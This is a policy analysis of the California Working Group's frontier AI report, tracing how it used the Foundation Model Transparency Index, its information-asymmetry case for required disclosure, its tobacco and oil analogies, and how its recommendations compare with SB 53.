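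The Working Group suggests that companies hosting open models publish usage figures, which the models' developers often lack. Some hosts would report downloads, while services that run the models would report queries or users. The suggestion draws on the open-models paper, in which Kapoor and colleagues suggested that developers work with services that run their models to monitor or moderate use. The Working Group adapted this idea to measure how widely the economy has adopted each model.

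These figures would be incomplete. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of customers, and people can pass copies on directly. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The approach should work better for the largest models because, according to NTIA, large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers. The 2025 Index also accounts for limits on what developers can know by restricting some of its questions about customers to distribution channels for which the developer has usage data.

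## Information asymmetry and the case for required disclosure

The Working Group's case for disclosure rules rests on information asymmetry: developers know things about their models that users, researchers and governments need and lack. The argument is spread over several chapters of the California report and has five steps:

1. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what could go wrong.
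2. Without that knowledge, the public can't make informed choices, and the state can't buy AI products, write rules or enforce them sensibly.
3. Companies have too little commercial reason to publish the information, especially when it is unflattering.
4. The state should therefore require them to disclose it.
5. Because companies can mislead, independent outsiders should be able to check what they disclose.

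The claim about commercial incentives is the easiest to dispute, and the 2025 Index only partly supports it. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help people sue its developer. They don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the most opaque topics.

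But some customers reward disclosure. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, which may be why developers that sell mainly to businesses scored highest. The market probably works worst for consumers, who can make little use of technical documents, and for people affected by a model who aren't customers.

Voluntary promises are also easy to drop, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, argued in its comments on the draft report. It cited an article accusing Google of breaking a 2023 commitment to publish reports on all significant new public models. CDT also expected companies to be more tempted to break such promises as models improve, since delaying a more capable model costs more revenue and disclosing its dangerous abilities does more harm to a company's reputation.

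### Asymmetry and opacity

The term "information asymmetry" appears six times in the California report, but never in the transparency chapter, which uses the Index. Three are in the histories of the tobacco and energy industries, two are in the chapter on adverse event reporting, and one is in the summary of public comments. Only one of the six has a citation, to a 2023 recommendation by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. The transparency chapter refers to "opacity" instead, and the report's list of principles refers to "information deficits."

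An information deficit exists when the public lacks some information, and it is an asymmetry if the developer has that information. The Index can establish only a deficit, because a developer that earns no point may not have the information either. Showing an asymmetry requires other evidence that the developer has it.

The 2025 edition of the Index offers some evidence that developers hold information the public lacks, because several companies explained why they didn't disclose it. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. This suggests that Anthropic has most of that information, though a standard reply doesn't prove it has every item. Google wrote that publishing its computing figures could help competitors work out its methods. IBM and Writer said they lacked information from the businesses that deploy their models. The Index team now usually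 awards a point to a developer that says it doesn't have the information and names the company that does. As a result, the scores reflect candor more accurately but public knowledge slightly less accurately.

The Working Group wrote that developers can't fully understand the technology's risks on their own, so it wanted outside testing as well as disclosure. This is compatible with information asymmetry, since developers can know more than everyone else even if their understanding is incomplete.

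### Wording from the 2023 Index

The transparency chapter draws on the Index for more than scores. Its second paragraph closely follows the background section of the 2023 paper, in which Bommasani and colleagues explained why transparency matters. Both texts state that "shared visibility engenders public trust" and cite the same book by the political scientist Russell Hardin. Both also say that describing the effects of digital technologies or proposing improvements requires enough understanding of industry practices, though the 2023 paper refers to what "researchers" can do and the California report to what "the public" can do. The two passages cite at least six of the same works in support of the same points.

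The paragraph is probably adapted from the 2023 paper or a later text by the same group. It is the most direct evidence that the California report drew on the Index's reasoning as well as its numbers.

The surrounding argument changed, however. The main historical warning in the 2023 paper's opening sections is social media, whose companies disclosed little about how they moderated content and shared user data. The authors stressed that a small group of companies was building a poorly understood technology that could affect billions of people. This is mainly an argument about unaccountable power. Unlike the tobacco and energy cases in the California report, it doesn't depend on companies knowing of a specific danger and keeping quiet about it.

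### Tobacco and oil

By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that emphasized uncertainty. When the government first required a warning on cigarette packs in 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line. Years of lawsuits ended in a 1998 settlement that required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion in the first 25 years.

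The energy case is similar. A 1968 study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. An engineer later warned the institute's task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months after that warning, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down such risks.

In both cases, though, independent scientists had reached the same conclusions as the companies. The public faced both secrecy and an organized effort to cast doubt on published evidence. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the tobacco case shows transparency alone is insufficient. The histories are therefore stronger evidence for independent checking than for disclosure by itself.

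The argument for required disclosure may fit AI better than it fit tobacco. Researchers could compare smokers with nonsmokers without a tobacco company's help, but they can't inspect a closed model's training data or a developer's internal tests unless the developer lets them.

Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already behave better than tobacco and oil companies did, because they publish safety reports, release model weights and invite outsiders to look for flaws. The Working Group replied that it wasn't attributing the same motives to AI companies, and that it was too early to tell whether they would live up to their public statements.

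The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Much of the California report's own evidence of growing biological and cyber risks comes from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose to publish. But companies that disclose voluntarily can stop, so the case for rules doesn't depend on developers being as dishonest as tobacco companies. OpenAI, for example, named the provider of its computing power in the 2024 Index but declined to do so in 2025.

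### Rules that produce evidence

Companies control much of the evidence, so legislators who wait for proof of harm may wait too long. The Working Group therefore proposes evidence-generating policy, meaning rules designed to produce the information that later policy will need. It cites two works for the idea. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* is by the Working Group's co-leads, both lead writers and others. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a February 2025 paper, is by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, none of whom worked on the California report.

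*Pitfalls* warns that demanding too much evidence before regulating can protect an industry, with tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. The paper may have inspired the Working Group's choice of cases, although the report doesn't cite it in its account of either industry. CDT cited the paper and the draft's tobacco section to argue that the evidence will develop too slowly unless policymakers act.

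To design disclosure rules, the Working Group asked what developers should disclose and to whom. It took these questions from two 2024 papers. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by the Index team and Arvind Narayanan, proposed a standard format for company disclosures. Noam Kolt and nine others wrote the second paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. None of these ten co-wrote the California report, though two, Markus Anderljung and Gillian Hadfield, reviewed its draft.

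The Working Group also had official models to follow. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish information about their training data and to give regulators and business customers further details, including about risk mitigation. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul promised public transparency, with more detail for trusted parties such as their home governments. According to Wan and colleagues, the EU drew on Stanford's 2023 Index for its transparency requirements, and Bommasani co-wrote the code of practice that explains how developers can comply.

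Three further recommendations would bring in information that developers don't volunteer:

- **Safe harbor for outside testers.** Many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* had proposed. The Working Group compared this to the protection that outside testers already have in cybersecurity.
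- **Protection for whistleblowers.** Existing laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts. But a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The Working Group therefore suggested covering more kinds of conduct, and raised the question of whether to protect contractors too.
- **Adverse event reporting.** Developers would have to report certain harms after release, and users could do so voluntarily. The Working Group advised starting with a narrow list of harms and sharing the reports with agencies that already regulate the affected field.

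The adverse event proposal builds on the federal committee's recommendation and on *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Neel Guha and colleagues. The Working Group doesn't cite the Guha paper for information asymmetry.

The Working Group suggested that developers might be exempt from mandatory reporting if they test enough before release and publish a summary. This exemption would weaken the proposal, because the reporting system is meant to find harms that such tests miss.

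The influence of earlier work by the report's own authors varies by recommendation:

| Recommendation | Earlier work | Authors who also wrote the California report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-generating policy | Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy | 8 of 20 |
| Evidence-generating policy | Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy | 0 of 3 |
| What to disclose, and to whom | Foundation Model Transparency Reports | 2 of 8 |
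| What to disclose, and to whom | Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development | 0 of 10 |
| Safe harbor | A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming | 2 of 23 |
| Adverse event reporting | AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem | 6 of 11 |

### Is more disclosure nearly free?

The Working Group answered most objections to disclosure with the general claim that, because AI companies' practices are still immature, the companies could disclose much more at "minimal, if any, cost" to privacy, security, trade secrets or innovation. It called this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

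The Index's evidence for required disclosure is strongest on security. The Working Group would publish general information about risks but let developers fix specific vulnerabilities before anyone reveals them. In the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues concluded that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

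Trade secrets are a harder problem for required disclosure. The Working Group proposed publishing what competitors already know and giving more sensitive information only to the government. This approach doesn't account for facts that might be harmless alone but revealing when combined. Google gave this reason for withholding its computing figures, arguing that competitors could combine them with a model's size, its architecture and a summary of its training data to reconstruct Google's methods. Reporting such facts confidentially to the government would avoid the problem, but it would also keep them from journalists and researchers, whom the Working Group relied on to hold companies accountable.

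IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything the index measures and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost only $10 million to build, so its example is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would lose by disclosing as much.

The Working Group also argued that disclosure places little burden on companies because they already produce much of the information for their own use. This is true only where the developer has information that outsiders lack. A developer that has never measured how people use its model would have to start collecting the data or get it from someone else.

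The claim that nobody would be worse off is too strong. A developer that reveals that it used copyrighted books may face expensive lawsuits. The Working Group itself expected companies with suspect safety practices to be more exposed to litigation than careful ones. That may be good for society, but it isn't a Pareto improvement. A more defensible claim is that some useful disclosures would burden developers little and that others are worth the burden.

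Critics also object that disclosure may accomplish too little. They use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that gives the appearance of progress while a company's conduct stays the same. The 2023 Index had already acknowledged this danger. CDT added that vague requirements can use up political will that better proposals need, and it asked the Working Group to tie each disclosure to a regulatory goal. The final report states that disclosure should be "purposeful, actionable, and outcome-focused" and that governments need a plan for using the information. CDT also suggested regular updates, because many small changes to a model can add up to a large one. The final report doesn't set such a schedule for developers.

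CDT's influence is clearest on free speech. It pointed out that US courts treat many disclosure requirements as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, and that recent rulings had cast doubt on some of California's own transparency laws. The Working Group added a passage on this to the final report and cited CDT's guide to the case law. According to that passage, a requirement is more likely to survive in court if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden isn't excessive. A requirement to disclose the amount of computing power used in training should meet that test fairly easily, but a requirement to disclose a company's judgment about which risks are acceptable might not.

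### SB 53 and the new indicators

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its main requirements took effect on January 1, 2026. The most demanding ones apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

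| Working Group's priority or recommendation | What SB 53 required when signed |
|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Nothing |
| Safety practices | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Security practices | Describe in the framework how the company protects unreleased model weights |
| Pre-deployment testing | Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators |
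| Downstream impact | Nothing on who uses a model or how much |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks |
| Adverse event reporting | Report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days |
| Safe harbor for outside testers | Nothing |

The law omits two priority areas, both of which the Working Group had supported by citing low Index scores. It does cover security and pre-deployment testing, for which the Working Group had cited no scores. The Index's numbers therefore can't explain the legislature's choices. An earlier California law, AB 2013, already required some disclosure about training data, which may account for one of the gaps.

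The timing suggests that the report influenced SB 53's disclosure duties more than its whistleblower protection. Wiener's bill had included whistleblower protection since February 2025, before the draft report appeared. He added the main disclosure duties in July, a few weeks after the final version. But those duties also had other precedents in SB 1047 and the Seoul commitments, which dealt with companies' safety plans.

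The Index changed in ways that match the Working Group's recommendations. The 2025 edition added indicators for whether a developer discloses a whistleblower policy, its position on legal action against good-faith researchers, and how it reports security and misuse incidents. The team designed these indicators between January and March 2025, while the Working Group was preparing its draft.

Wan and colleagues cite the California report as a source for the indicators on incident reporting and whistleblowers, and credit the safe harbor indicator to earlier work led by Shayne Longpre. But the indicators had been designed by March and the final report came out in June, so the citation can't establish where the indicators came from. Because the two projects shared authors, the ideas could have passed in either direction.
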